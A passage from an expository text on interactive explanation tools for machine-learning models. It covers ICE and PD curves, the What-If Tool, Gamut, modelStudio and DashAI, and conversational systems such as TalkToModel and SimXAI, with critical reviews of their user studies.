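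A list of single changes, like a set of ICE curves, can leave out useful combinations. For flat A, the list would include adding a lift but not moving to a higher floor, although doing both raises the predicted rent far more than adding the lift alone.

Prospector offers some protection against extrapolation. Values that the developers know are impossible appear in grey, and the label snaps back to the last possible value. This works for a negative age, for example, but not for a fifth-floor flat without a lift, where each value is possible by itself.

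The suggestions are also easy to read as causal. In the slides for Perer, *Data-Driven Healthcare*, an invented patient's prediction drops from 0.95 to 0.45 when body mass index goes from 22 to 20 and glucose from 160 to 140. The example doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show that a real patient who reached those values would halve their risk, because the model learned from patients who had low readings for many different reasons. Even so, according to *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), healthcare professionals asked for an interactive interface that would help them suggest actions to lower a patient's risk.

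### The dip in the glucose curve

The developers evaluated Prospector with five data scientists, who used it for four months on models that predicted diabetes in 4,000 patients. The system's best-known example is an averaged PD curve for glucose. Predicted risk should rise with glucose, but the curve dipped in the middle, at around 105 according to notes from Virginia Tech's *Reading Group* (2019).

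The histogram below the curve explained the valley. Most patients had a glucose value of exactly 105 because someone had filled in missing readings with the average.

Suppose, for example, that 900 patients have no reading and a 5 per cent risk of diabetes, while 100 have a real reading of 105 and a 15 per cent risk. Filling in the missing readings with 105 gives all 1,000 patients the same value, and their average risk is 6 per cent. A model that learns this average will underestimate the risk for the 100 patients with real readings by 9 percentage points.

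The flaw would also make the what-if function misleading. A patient with a glucose value of 95 could lower their predicted risk by raising it to 105, and a search for impactful changes might suggest doing so. The example is good evidence for putting a histogram under every curve, but weaker evidence for editing cases, since a printed PD plot with a histogram would have exposed the same problem.

### Editing, searching and plotting on one screen

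Google's What-If Tool combines editing with PD plots and a search for counterfactuals. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues demonstrate it on US census data in *The What-If Tool* (2019). They use a neural network and a linear classifier to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One panel shows each person as a dot, and clicking a dot opens that person's values for editing.

Wexler and colleagues picked a person on whom the models disagreed. The linear classifier predicted a high income, but the network gave a high income a score of only 0.336. The person had reported capital gains of $3,411. Raising this to $20,000 increased the network's score to 0.991, so larger gains seemed to raise the predicted income.

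The counterfactual search complicated this conclusion. It finds the most similar person in the data who received the other classification. The most similar person the network classified as high-income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains.

A plot of the network's score against capital gains resolved the puzzle by showing that small gains lowered the score compared with no gains or large ones. About 90 per cent of the people in the data had no capital gains, including many with high incomes, so the network learned to treat zero differently from a small amount. The linear classifier could not learn this pattern because its score can only rise or fall steadily with the gains.

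The tool calls both of its curves partial dependence plots. The one for a selected person is an ICE curve, and the "global" one is the average over all the loaded cases. By default, each curve is computed at 10 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Capital gains run up to 100,000 dollars, so the first two values are 0 and about 11,100, and the plot could miss a dip near 3,411. Users can choose a narrower range, but they need a reason to, which the edit and the counterfactual provided in this example.

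To find the nearest counterfactual, the tool adds up the distances between two cases on each feature. For a numerical feature, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it is zero if the categories match, and otherwise the probability that two random cases share a category.

Suppose the landlord of flat A looks for the most similar flat with a predicted rent above 450 euros. Flat B is at a distance of 2.4 (1.9 for the floor and 0.5 for the lift), and flat C is at 2.6, so the search returns flat B, which has a predicted rent of 480 euros. Flat B is a real flat, which avoids extrapolation, but it differs from A in two features, and the landlord can't tell from the search which of them matters. The landlord can find out by changing flat A's features one at a time. Its predicted rent is only 420 euros with just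 the lift added and 320 euros with just the move to the fourth floor, so it needs both changes to exceed 450 euros.

### What practitioners found with it

Wexler and colleagues report three examples of people using the tool on their own models. In one, a machine-learning researcher loaded 2,000 cases for a model already in production, edited some values by hand and then looked at the plots. The curve for one feature that should have mattered was flat for every case the researcher examined. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was keeping the feature from reaching the model in production.

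This finding depended on the curves for individual cases, since a flat average could have come from effects that cancelled out.

In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. Plots of the training data led the engineer to a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements. The test data had the same bug, so the error rates had looked normal. There is no report that editing values helped the engineer find the bug.

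In the third case, MIT students trained a linear model on records of Boston police stops to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, time and officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer was the most salient feature, ahead of age, gender and race.

The distance formula makes this conclusion less secure. If 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, two random records would have a 1 in 500 chance of sharing an officer, so changing the officer would add only 0.002 to the distance. Changing the gender would add 0.5 if the records were evenly split. The search is therefore strongly biased towards counterfactuals with a different officer, regardless of the model's weights. The students also concentrated on stops with scores near 0.5, where a small change in any feature can flip the classification.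 The officer's identity clearly affected the model's output, but comparing the effects of all the features across all the stops would have been a better test of which mattered most.

In an early version, moving a classification threshold immediately rearranged the dots on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the developers replaced the dots in that view with simpler tables and curves.

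### Gamut, where the curves are the model

In the rent model, a user who edits one flat learns little about the others. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a model without interactions. Gamut is an interactive display for generalized additive models. It has three linked panels:

- **Shape curves.** Each feature has a line chart of its contribution, with a histogram underneath. A dot marks the selected case, and moving the cursor along the line shows what the final prediction would be at other values.
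- **Instance explanations.** A waterfall chart starts from the average prediction and adds the selected case's contributions one at a time, from largest to smallest. A second chart shows another case for comparison.
- **Data table.** Users can sort and filter the raw data, and find the cases most similar to the selected one.

In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, two houses had predicted prices of 190,606 and 188,620 dollars. The first had a quality rating of 8, which added 22,295 dollars to its prediction, and the second had a rating of 6, which subtracted 14,340. The other features must therefore have contributed almost 35,000 dollars more to the second house's prediction than to the first's. The waterfall charts show how much each feature contributed to that difference.

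The shape curves look like PD curves, but the model computes its predictions from them. Moving a house's rating from 6 to 8 adds 36,635 dollars to the prediction for every house, so there are no opposite effects for an average to hide. Hohman and colleagues also say that PD assumes uncorrelated features, whereas the shape curves take correlation into account because the training algorithm fits them together. But this contrast is between types of model. Friedman showed that the PD curve for a feature in an additive model has the same shape as the model's component for that feature, however strongly the features are correlated. Fitting the curves together also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm divides an effect sensibly between correlated features. If a table gave area in both square metres and square feet, the algorithm could split the effect between the two columns in any proportion.

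### How 12 data scientists used it

Hohman and colleagues observed 12 data scientists at a large technology company, half of whom had only a year of experience with machine learning. Each participant explored two models, one that predicted a quantity and one that predicted a category. They first wrote down their own hypotheses, then answered about 10 prepared questions per model while thinking aloud.

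All 12 participants used both global and local explanations, often switching between them. The less experienced tended to prefer explanations of single predictions, those with more experience used the shape curves more, and the most expert moved easily between the two. One participant noticed from a waterfall chart that many small contributions added up to a sizeable part of a prediction, so looking only at the top features would have been misleading. Most participants often asked what-if questions, to answer the prepared questions and to check whether the model's predictions changed sensibly.

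The participants were also quick to explain what they saw, before asking whether it was correct. Gamut's curves are always accurate about the model, so participants risked mistaking a flaw in the model or the data for a fact about houses or patients. With a PD curve from another type of model, the user would also have to ask whether the curve itself was misleading. Someone equally quick to explain could come up with a medical reason for the valley in Prospector's glucose curve.

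All 12 participants answered every question successfully and wanted to use Gamut on their own data. These results are weak evidence about the value of interaction, because nobody answered the questions with static charts and the researchers wrote the questions to exercise Gamut's functions. The link between experience and preferred explanation is also tentative with so few participants. The observation about rationalizing is more credible because it went against the developers' interests.

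### Interactive against static explanations

Controlled experiments give a less favourable picture of interaction. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use interactive or static interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. People understood the algorithm better with the interactive interfaces, but took longer. Editing inputs should improve understanding, since it gives people direct practice in predicting the output. But understanding an algorithm does not necessarily help people make better decisions with its advice.

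Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested decisions directly, with 1,296 crowdworkers for each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants used seven features to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. After training on a few examples, each participant judged 20 cases. Ten resembled the model's training data, and ten came from a group that the researchers had left out of that data, which was younger defendants in the first two tasks and shorter biographies in the third.

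The static explanation showed the model's prediction and coloured the features by the direction of their influence. With the interactive version, participants could also change a defendant's features or delete words from a biography and see the new prediction. The researchers assigned 216 people to each of six conditions. Each condition combined interactive, static or no help during training with the same or less help during the 20 decisions.

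Without any help, people were right about as often as the model on the unfamiliar defendants, and less often elsewhere:

| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

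Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any of the tasks. In the two court tasks, no form of help made a significant difference. Seeing the model's advice helped people guess professions, but being able to edit the text did not measurably help them further. Editing did not reduce over-reliance either. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations from start to finish agreed with the model's wrong predictions most often, although not significantly more than those with static ones. The samples were large enough to detect small effects, so a substantial benefit would probably have shown up.

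Nevertheless, significantly more participants found the help useful during their decisions when they could edit the cases, in both court tasks but not in the profession task. Participants who could edit the cases also spent longer on the study, 12 minutes compared with 7 in the other conditions, partly because the group without any help had a shorter training phase.

A pilot study with 15 people suggests one reason for the lack of benefit. Some participants ignored the controls unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a demonstration video and reminders before the main experiment.

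Editing may also have drawn attention to the wrong features. When asked which features had most influenced their decisions, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often in the pretrial task, and prior convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu, Lai and Tan warn that interaction could reinforce existing biases. Their evidence for this is mixed. Race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so some participants may just have noticed the correlation. The answers also describe what people thought had influenced them, which may differ from what did.

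The results of the two experiments are compatible. A participant who edits a defendant's age can learn how the model uses age, but not whether its prediction for this defendant is right. The model was only slightly better than chance on the unfamiliar defendants, so even understanding it perfectly would have been of limited use.

The experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan was also a hard test for editing, because all three models were linear. In a linear model, a given edit changes the underlying score by the same amount in every case, so a list of weights contains everything a user could learn from the sliders. The interactive version also displayed those weights as numbers, while the static version did not, so the comparison didn't test editing alone. Sliders can show a user more with a model like the one for rents, where no single weight could describe the effect of the floor.

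## Several kinds of explanation in one interactive system

A slider or an ICE curve can tell a user what happens to a prediction when one feature changes, but not which features matter most or whether other cases behave the same way. Developers therefore combine several kinds of explanation in one tool. A multi-view system shows them in separate panels, often with summaries of the data, and usually links the panels so that selecting a case or feature in one updates the others. Gamut's linked panels are an example, and so is the loan-approval dashboard that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*

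A multi-modal explanation system presents explanations in several forms, such as curves, attributions, counterfactuals and text. *Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the term for a combination of text and pictures, and its system has no PD or ICE curves. The systems modelStudio and DashAI combine such curves with other forms of explanation, but their developers describe them as interactive or complementary rather than multi-modal.

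Combining methods is useful because each one addresses a single question and its result raises another. For flat D in the rent example, SHAP assigns the floor only 5 of the 190 euros by which the prediction exceeds the average. The flat's ICE curve, however, rises from 660 euros on the first floor to 740 on the fifth, so the floor matters a lot for this flat. This raises the question of whether other flats behave the same way. They can't all do so, because the PD curve is flat, and colouring the ICE curves by lift shows which ones differ. An analyst who had looked only at SHAP or only at PD would have wrongly concluded that the floor hardly matters.

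Users' preferences also differ. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Explainability*, a page about its research on explanations of loan decisions, reports that participants in an eye-tracking experiment found some explanations useful only in certain scenarios and did not always prefer the simplest ones.

### How common these interfaces are

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on interfaces that explain AI systems. It counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. These numbers probably overstate how common interaction is, because the search required the word "interface" or a word beginning with "interact".

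The review counted PD plots only 4 times, compared with 32 for feature importance, 28 for counterfactuals and 27 for Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. This is surprising because tabular data was the most common type, used in 61 interfaces. One reason may be that the review included only papers with a user study, while many analysts draw PD plots with a programming library, outside any study.

The studies measured how people felt about these interfaces more often than how well they performed tasks with them. Trust was measured 33 times and satisfaction 20 times, but task performance only 14 times.

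### A grammar for moving between views

If a system offers many views, its users need to know which one to open next. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, wrote formal rules for this. They first sorted 17 methods by what they explain (one case, the whole model or the data) and how they explain it. "Parts" methods show how much each feature contributes, "profile" methods show what happens along the range of one feature, and "distribution" methods show which values are common. The table gives examples:

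| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | SHAP, Break-down | ICE curve | – |
| Whole model | Permutation importance | PD, ALE | – |
| Data | Correlations | Scatter plot | Histogram, box plot |

Break-down is a feature attribution method that works like SHAP but sets the features in a single order instead of averaging over all possible orders.

The rules form a context-free grammar, a device linguists and computer scientists use to define which sequences of symbols are valid. Here the symbols are explanations, and a valid sequence is a sensible analysis. The main steps are:

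- From the attribution for one case, choose a feature and open its ICE curve, or go to the importance ranking for the whole model.
- From an ICE curve, go to the histogram of that feature or to its PD or ALE curve.
- From the importance ranking, choose a feature and open its PD or ALE curve, or look at correlations in the data.
- From a PD or ALE curve, go to a plot of the raw data for the same feature or to its histogram.

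After following one branch, the user can go back and choose another. An analysis can start with the attribution for one case, the importance ranking or the data, but not with an ICE or PD curve, because the user must first choose a feature.

The steps lead from one case to the model and from the model to the data, but none leads from a PD curve to an ICE curve, which is a serious gap. Someone who starts with the importance ranking and finds a flat PD curve for floor would need the ICE curves to see that opposite effects cancel, but by following the rules they would go to the data instead. The table also omits interaction scores, pair plots and counterfactuals. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their list of methods may be incomplete.

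### From one footballer to the raw data

Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate the grammar on a boosted tree model that estimates footballers' market values from data in the video game FIFA 20. For Cristiano Ronaldo, the model predicts 38 million euros. Their analysis has six steps:

1. **What drives this estimate?** The attributions show that Ronaldo's ratings for reactions and ball control raise it the most. Age is the only feature that lowers it.
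2. **What if Ronaldo were younger or older?** On the ICE curve for age, the highest value is more than three times the lowest.
3. **How many players are that age?** The histogram shows that the vast majority are younger, so the model may have learned little about players like Ronaldo.
4. **Is the effect of age typical?** The PD curve also falls with age, by a factor of about five.
5. **Do the data show the same pattern?** The researchers suspect that young players have lower skills, so they compare the PD curve with the average recorded value at each age.
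6. **Which features matter most overall?** Permutation importance puts reactions, age and ball control at the top.

The fifth step is needed because the raw averages, unlike the PD curve, combine the effect of age with the effect of skills players gain as they get older.

The example also shows how several views can leave a problem hidden. At its young end, the ICE curve shows the predicted value of a teenager with Ronaldo's ratings, a combination that must be extremely rare. The histogram doesn't reveal this, because it shows plenty of young players but not their skills. The PD curve isn't an independent check, because many of the ICE curves it averages have the same problem. The correlations between age and skill would help, but the grammar lets the user reach them from the importance ranking, not from either curve.

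The software package for this kind of analysis, modelStudio, calculates the explanations automatically and saves them as an interactive web page. Users choose a case from a drop-down list, select a feature and arrange the panels, so they can move between views more freely than the formal rules allow. The page works without a server, so it is easy to send to a colleague. However, users can only choose among explanations prepared in advance, whereas in the What-If Tool they can edit a case and run the model again.

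### Auditing predictions of kidney injury

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether additional explanations help people find a model's mistakes. They used records of 390 patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Poland, with some values slightly altered for anonymity. A random forest predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury from two blood measurements and ten yes-or-no features, such as diabetes and fever. The model was right for about 90 per cent of patients.

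The analysis covers 30 people with some knowledge of data science. A 31st person completed the questionnaire, but the researchers excluded them for answering "I don't know" every time. At least 27 of the 31 were bachelor's or master's students.

Each participant judged whether the model's prediction was correct for 12 patients. It was wrong for six of them, so accepting every prediction would have scored 50 per cent. For each patient, participants answered the same question on three successive screens, each of which added more explanations:

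| Screen | Explanations | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break-down | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| 2 | The same, plus the ICE curve for the most important feature | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 | The same, plus SHAP and a second ICE curve | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points between the first and third screens, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8 to 5.2 per cent. Two statistical tests across the 12 patients gave p-values of 0.002 and 0.004 for the gain in accuracy.

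Participants also named what had influenced each decision most. Of the 360 answers, 35.3 per cent were the explanations added on the third screen, 27.5 per cent the first ICE curve, 19.2 per cent the comparison of local with global explanations, and 16.7 per cent Break-down. Baniecki and colleagues treat the 19.2 per cent as support for combining views, but the share is modest and reflects what participants believed had influenced them.

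### Did combining the views help?

The study has no control group, so the gain could have several causes. Some of it may come from guessing. The researchers counted "I don't know" as incorrect, so a participant who replaced it with a guess had an even chance of being right. If all the participants who stopped answering "I don't know" had guessed, accuracy would have risen by almost 4 percentage points. Accuracy still rose from 60 to 69 per cent when "I don't know" answers were excluded, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

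Practice with the task is also an unlikely explanation. Participants saw all three screens for one patient before moving on to the next, so anything they learned from earlier patients would have helped them on the first screen too. But by the later screens they had had more time to think about the patient, and being asked the same question again may have prompted some of them to reconsider. A group that saw the Break-down chart three times would have shown how much these effects contributed.

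The remaining gain could come from one especially useful chart, since the first ICE curve added 11.4 points and the SHAP chart and second ICE curve together added only 2.2. Break-down shows how much a feature contributes at the patient's own value, while the ICE curve also shows whether the patient is close to a point where the prediction changes sharply, which could be useful on its own. Testing whether the combination matters would require another group that saw only the ICE curve.

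The first screen also tested more than a single explanation, because permutation importance and the PD curves for the two most important features were available throughout. Participants could therefore compare local and global views from the start. The choice of patients may also have favoured the full set of explanations. Three experts had reviewed 24 patients using all the explanations, and the researchers kept the 12 on whom the experts agreed most.

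Accuracy varied widely between patients, which the averages don't show. For one patient, 3 of the 30 participants were right on the first screen, 16 on the second and 10 on the third. From the second screen to the third, accuracy fell for three patients, rose for five and stayed the same for four.

More explanations could also make people confidently wrong. For another patient, only 2 participants answered correctly on each of the first two screens. But the number of "definitely" answers rose from 6 to 13, so at least 11 people were certain of a wrong answer after seeing the ICE curve.

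The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an ICE curve can help someone who has seen only an attribution, at least with a simple model and selected cases. It provides little evidence about the grammar or modelStudio, because participants answered a questionnaire with fixed charts and could not choose which explanations to view. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the gains should be interpreted with the before-and-after design in mind.

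### PD, permutation importance and SHAP in DashAI

Programs for training models without writing code make it easy to build a model but rarely help users understand it. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added PD plots, permutation importance and SHAP to one such program, DashAI, and let people operate it themselves.

Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts took part. Half of each group generated and analysed the three explanations one after another, and the other half worked with them together. The success rates were:

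| Task | Participants who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open the explanations | 100% |
| Generate and analyse permutation importance | 100% |
| Generate and analyse PD | 90% |
| Generate and analyse SHAP | 80% |
| Compare all three | 90% |

The 90 per cent for PD means 18 of the 20 participants succeeded. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the study can't establish that PD is easier than SHAP. The score also combines operating the software with analysing the result. Someone can produce a PD plot and describe it correctly without realizing that it hides opposite effects or relies on impossible cases.

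The order of presentation made no significant difference to satisfaction (U = 38, p = 0.38). U comes from comparing every person in one group with every person in the other, which gives 100 pairs here. If the groups were equally satisfied, each would be expected to have the higher rating in about 50 pairs, and the actual split was 38 to 62. With groups of ten, the split would have to be about 23 to 77 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The test also compared only satisfaction, so it does not show which presentation leads to better understanding.

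Experts were more critical than novices, particularly about whether the explanations were detailed and complete enough. The overall difference in satisfaction was not quite significant (p = 0.082), but it is plausible because experts are more likely to notice what a PD plot leaves out.

Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations made the model seem more predictable and increased confidence in it. The study cannot support this, since no group used DashAI without explanations. People might have given the same ratings after just training a model and looking at its predictions. The questionnaire on trust was not very reliable either, with an internal consistency of 0.60, below the usual threshold of 0.7.

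### Other ways to combine explanations

Three other systems combine explanations without PD or ICE curves. IXAII (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) offers four methods. SHAP and LIME both produce attributions, LIME by fitting a simple model to predictions near the selected case. Anchors finds an if-then rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and DiCE generates several different counterfactuals. Users can switch between charts, tables, text and rules, and choose one of five views designed for groups such as developers, regulators and people affected by a decision.

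IXAII's evaluation consisted of interviews with three experts and four lay users, who were mostly positive. One lay user with no previous knowledge could answer most of the exercise questions. Two experts wanted more ways for developers to explore the data, such as detailed histograms. The demonstration used the iris flower dataset, which has only four features, so it did not test how people cope with many features and many views at once.

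*A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning* (Lopes, Soares and colleagues, 2025) describes Explain-ML, which lets users change a model as well as inspect it. The tool explains a random forest that sorts web pages into categories by the words they contain. Its five tabs show accuracy measures, the number of pages in each category, the most important words, explanations of single predictions and the errors for each category. A user can remove a word, retrain the model and compare the results with earlier versions.

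Removing a feature and retraining shows what the algorithm would learn without it. This is a different what-if question from editing a case, which shows how the existing model responds. When Lopes and colleagues removed the words "computer" and "science", which had seemed too general to be useful, the accuracy measures got slightly worse and the model began to mistake one student's page for a faculty member's.

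Six researchers with machine-learning experience tried the tool in 2019, and all said they would use it. They looked at the same explanations but chose different changes. One participant removed words that seemed irrelevant and altered other settings. This made the model less accurate, but the participant trusted it more because the remaining words made sense, saying, "I can explain it much better." An appealing explanation can therefore lead users to prefer a less accurate model, although it is sometimes reasonable to give up a little accuracy for a model that people can check.

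Finzel and colleagues let users ask for more detail in steps. Their model consists of logical rules learned from examples. One rule in their demonstration is that a living being tracks down another if the first is a herbivore and the second is a plant. The system offers three levels of explanation:

- **Global.** The user asks what "tracks down" means and gets the general rules.
- **Local.** The user asks why Bobby the rabbit tracks down a dandelion. The answer is that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant.
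- **Drill-down.** The user asks why one of those statements is true, and can go on asking until the answer is a basic fact. The system can then show a picture.

All the answers about an example come from one logical proof, so they cannot contradict one another. PD, SHAP and permutation importance may disagree because each summarizes the model differently. But this consistency requires a model made of readable rules, and the paper does not test whether people understand the explanations better.

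### When the views disagree

Two views can disagree even when the software has calculated both correctly. For flat D, Break-down gives the floor a contribution of +40 or −30 euros, depending on the order of the features, while SHAP gives it +5. The difference is a sign that floor and lift interact, but someone who sees both charts could easily mistake it for an error. In the kidney study, participants saw Break-down and SHAP on the same screen.

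Other disagreements can also tell the analyst what to check:

| Views that disagree | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| ICE and PD | The feature interacts with another, so this case differs from the average |
| PD and ALE | The feature interacts with a correlated one, or PD relies on extrapolation |
| PD and averages in the raw data | Other features change along with this one, or the model fits poorly |
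| Break-down and SHAP | The features interact, so the order matters |
| PD-based importance and permutation importance | Opposite effects cancel in the PD curve |

Agreement can be more misleading, because several methods may rely on the same unrealistic cases. The altered rent model from earlier predicts 200 euros less for high flats without a lift, although the data contain no such flats. Its PD curve for floor drops, and the SHAP contribution of the floor for flat D is −45 euros instead of +5. Both suggest that a high floor lowers the rent. They agree because both methods put flats A and C on a high floor without a lift.

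Flat D's ICE curve still rises by 20 euros per floor because the flat has a lift, and the ALE curve does not change either. A second view is therefore useful when it relies on different cases from the first, since another chart based on the same cases mostly makes readers more confident without giving them new evidence.

### The cost of another view

Each new view takes time to read, and users have to work out how it relates to the others. In the kidney study, 21 participants commented on possible problems with additional explanations; 15 mentioned the mental effort, and 7 said that extra charts could distract from the most important factors. Several also warned that the charts needed clear instructions. Of the 19 who commented on benefits, 18 said that more explanations gave them more information.

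The questionnaire's 36 judgments took about 45 minutes, or a little over a minute each. That is manageable for an audit of 12 patients, but a doctor who sees a prediction for every patient may not have the time. For routine use, a sensible design would show the attribution and one ICE curve first, and the rest on request. Cappuccio and colleagues found similar advice in the papers they reviewed, which recommend revealing information gradually and adjusting the detail to the user's expertise.

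Hiding views can also leave users unaware of what they are missing. Someone who sees a smooth ICE curve has little reason to ask whether the data contain similar cases. The curve should therefore include marks for the data from the start, and the system could automatically open a second view when the two views conflict, for example when a case's ICE curve rises while the PD curve is flat.

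## Asking for explanations in conversation

In an interface with many views, users must work out which view answers their question. A dialogue system lets them type the question in ordinary language, then selects a method for them, runs it on the model and returns text, a plot or both.

### From a question to a calculation

Suppose a landlord asks what the four flats in the rent example would cost on average if they were all on the fifth floor. The system has to do three things:

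1. Translate the question into a command: set the floor to 5 in every row, then predict.
2. Run the command. The predictions are 300, 500, 540 and 740 euros, with an average of 520.
3. Turn the result into a reply.

The 520 euros is one point on the PD curve for floor, and repeating the command for the other floors gives the whole curve. If the landlord then asks about "only the ones without a lift", the system has to keep the earlier command and add a filter. The average is then 420 euros, compared with 500 for the same two flats on the first floor. The follow-up question reveals an effect that the horizontal PD curve hides, but only because the landlord thought to ask about lifts.

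*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. A language model translates each question into a small formal language, with commands that filter the data, change a feature, make predictions, rank features or find counterfactuals. Two other commands look up the last filter and the last operation, so users can ask follow-up questions. The software blocks any output that breaks the grammar, so every command is valid, but it may still not match what the user asked.

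In one TalkToModel example, the share of patients over 30 predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent when their body mass index is increased by 10. This resembles a PD calculation, except that PD sets every patient's index to the same value instead of adding 10 to each. TalkToModel's list of commands doesn't include one for PD or ICE plots.

Slack and colleagues tested the translation on questions that crowdworkers had reworded. Their best language model produced exactly the right command for 64 to 77 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset. For questions that needed a combination of commands not in the training examples, the figure was only 24 to 51 per cent. The replies come from templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the results, so the wording can't distort the numbers.

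### Who writes the reply

Newer systems use the language model for more steps. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's translation, dialogue and template components with a single language model that can call functions. The model determines whether a question needs a function, selects one and fills in the inputs from the conversation. If an input is missing, it prompts the user for it. After the function runs, the model writes the reply.

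SimXAI chose the right function for 86 per cent of 462 single questions, and for 96 per cent of 31 questions from long conversations about a heart rate model. In a separate test, 91.5 to 93.6 per cent of its replies were faithful to the function's output. The unfaithful replies are a new kind of error, which templates avoid. Users still seem to benefit overall. In a study with 30 people, Nguyen and colleagues kept TalkToModel's explanation methods and replaced only the conversational part, and participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns.

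Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, prevent the language model from misreporting results by never showing them to it. When a user asks about patient 42, the language model chooses the functions and writes a sentence about what it will retrieve. The program then runs the functions and displays the results through templates. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model. However, the language model can't point out anything unusual in a result, such as a dip in a curve.

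*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) adds a plan that the user can edit. Three copies of a language model, set to different levels of randomness, each propose a sequence of tools, and another model call merges the proposals. The user can add, remove or reorder steps before the plan runs. ECHO has built-in tools, such as one that searches the training data. It also turns every function in the predictive model's code into a tool, so a developer could make PD calculations available by adding one function.

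Vanbrabant and colleagues tried ECHO on three models themselves, without editing its plans. When they asked why a patient was at risk of heart disease, ECHO proposed three plans with plausible reasons, but only one would have led to a correct answer. ECHO could also read the full structure of the model, a decision tree, but misinterpreted it, overlooking that raising the patient's blood pressure to 110 would change the prediction to "not at risk" with 93 per cent certainty. This emerged only when they asked a what-if question, which ECHO answered by running the model instead of reading its structure.

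An ICE curve for blood pressure would have shown the change at a glance, but ECHO replies only in text. A later paper, *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025), proposes an interface in which the on-screen plots and the language model use the same functions.

### Can a language model read a curve?

A system that describes curves in words first has to read them correctly. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested this with 31 curves from generalized additive models, which they gave to two language models as lists of numbers:

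| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognize a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of them very nearly were. Both language models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the difference between the two shows how quickly this skill improved.

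Bordt and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the curve or repeating what it had learned elsewhere. They swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4's description changed accordingly, and it called the result counterintuitive. For a model of deaths from pneumonia, GPT-4 reported that the predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It suggested that there might be too few such patients, or that they might receive more intensive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful, but both explanations are guesses that someone would have to check against the data.

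These curves are the model itself, whereas a PD curve, like the flat one for floor, can mislead even someone who reads it correctly. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) bases its explanations on ALE instead of PD to avoid the errors that correlated features can cause.

Fluent text doesn't show that a language model used the results. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compares 660 generated explanations, some based on SHAP or LIME results and some written without them. The language models wrote coherent explanations from the context alone, and having the results slightly improved only one of the rated qualities, relevance to experts. The raters were also language models, so people might have noticed more of a difference.

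*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) goes further and warns against generated narratives for tables of data in general. It argues that language models lose a number's magnitude when they split it into pieces of text, but GPT-4's results on the curves suggest that this is less of a problem than it sounds. It also warns that readers trust a coherent story whether or not it matches the model being explained, and this concern is harder to dismiss.

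Two other studies used language models as judges. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), the judges rated explanations, including PD, higher when the text came with a plot. These ratings show that the judges preferred explanations with plots, but not that they read the plots correctly. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the judges' answers were no more accurate when a written narrative was added to the other information. An estimated 32 per cent were correct without the narrative and 28 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

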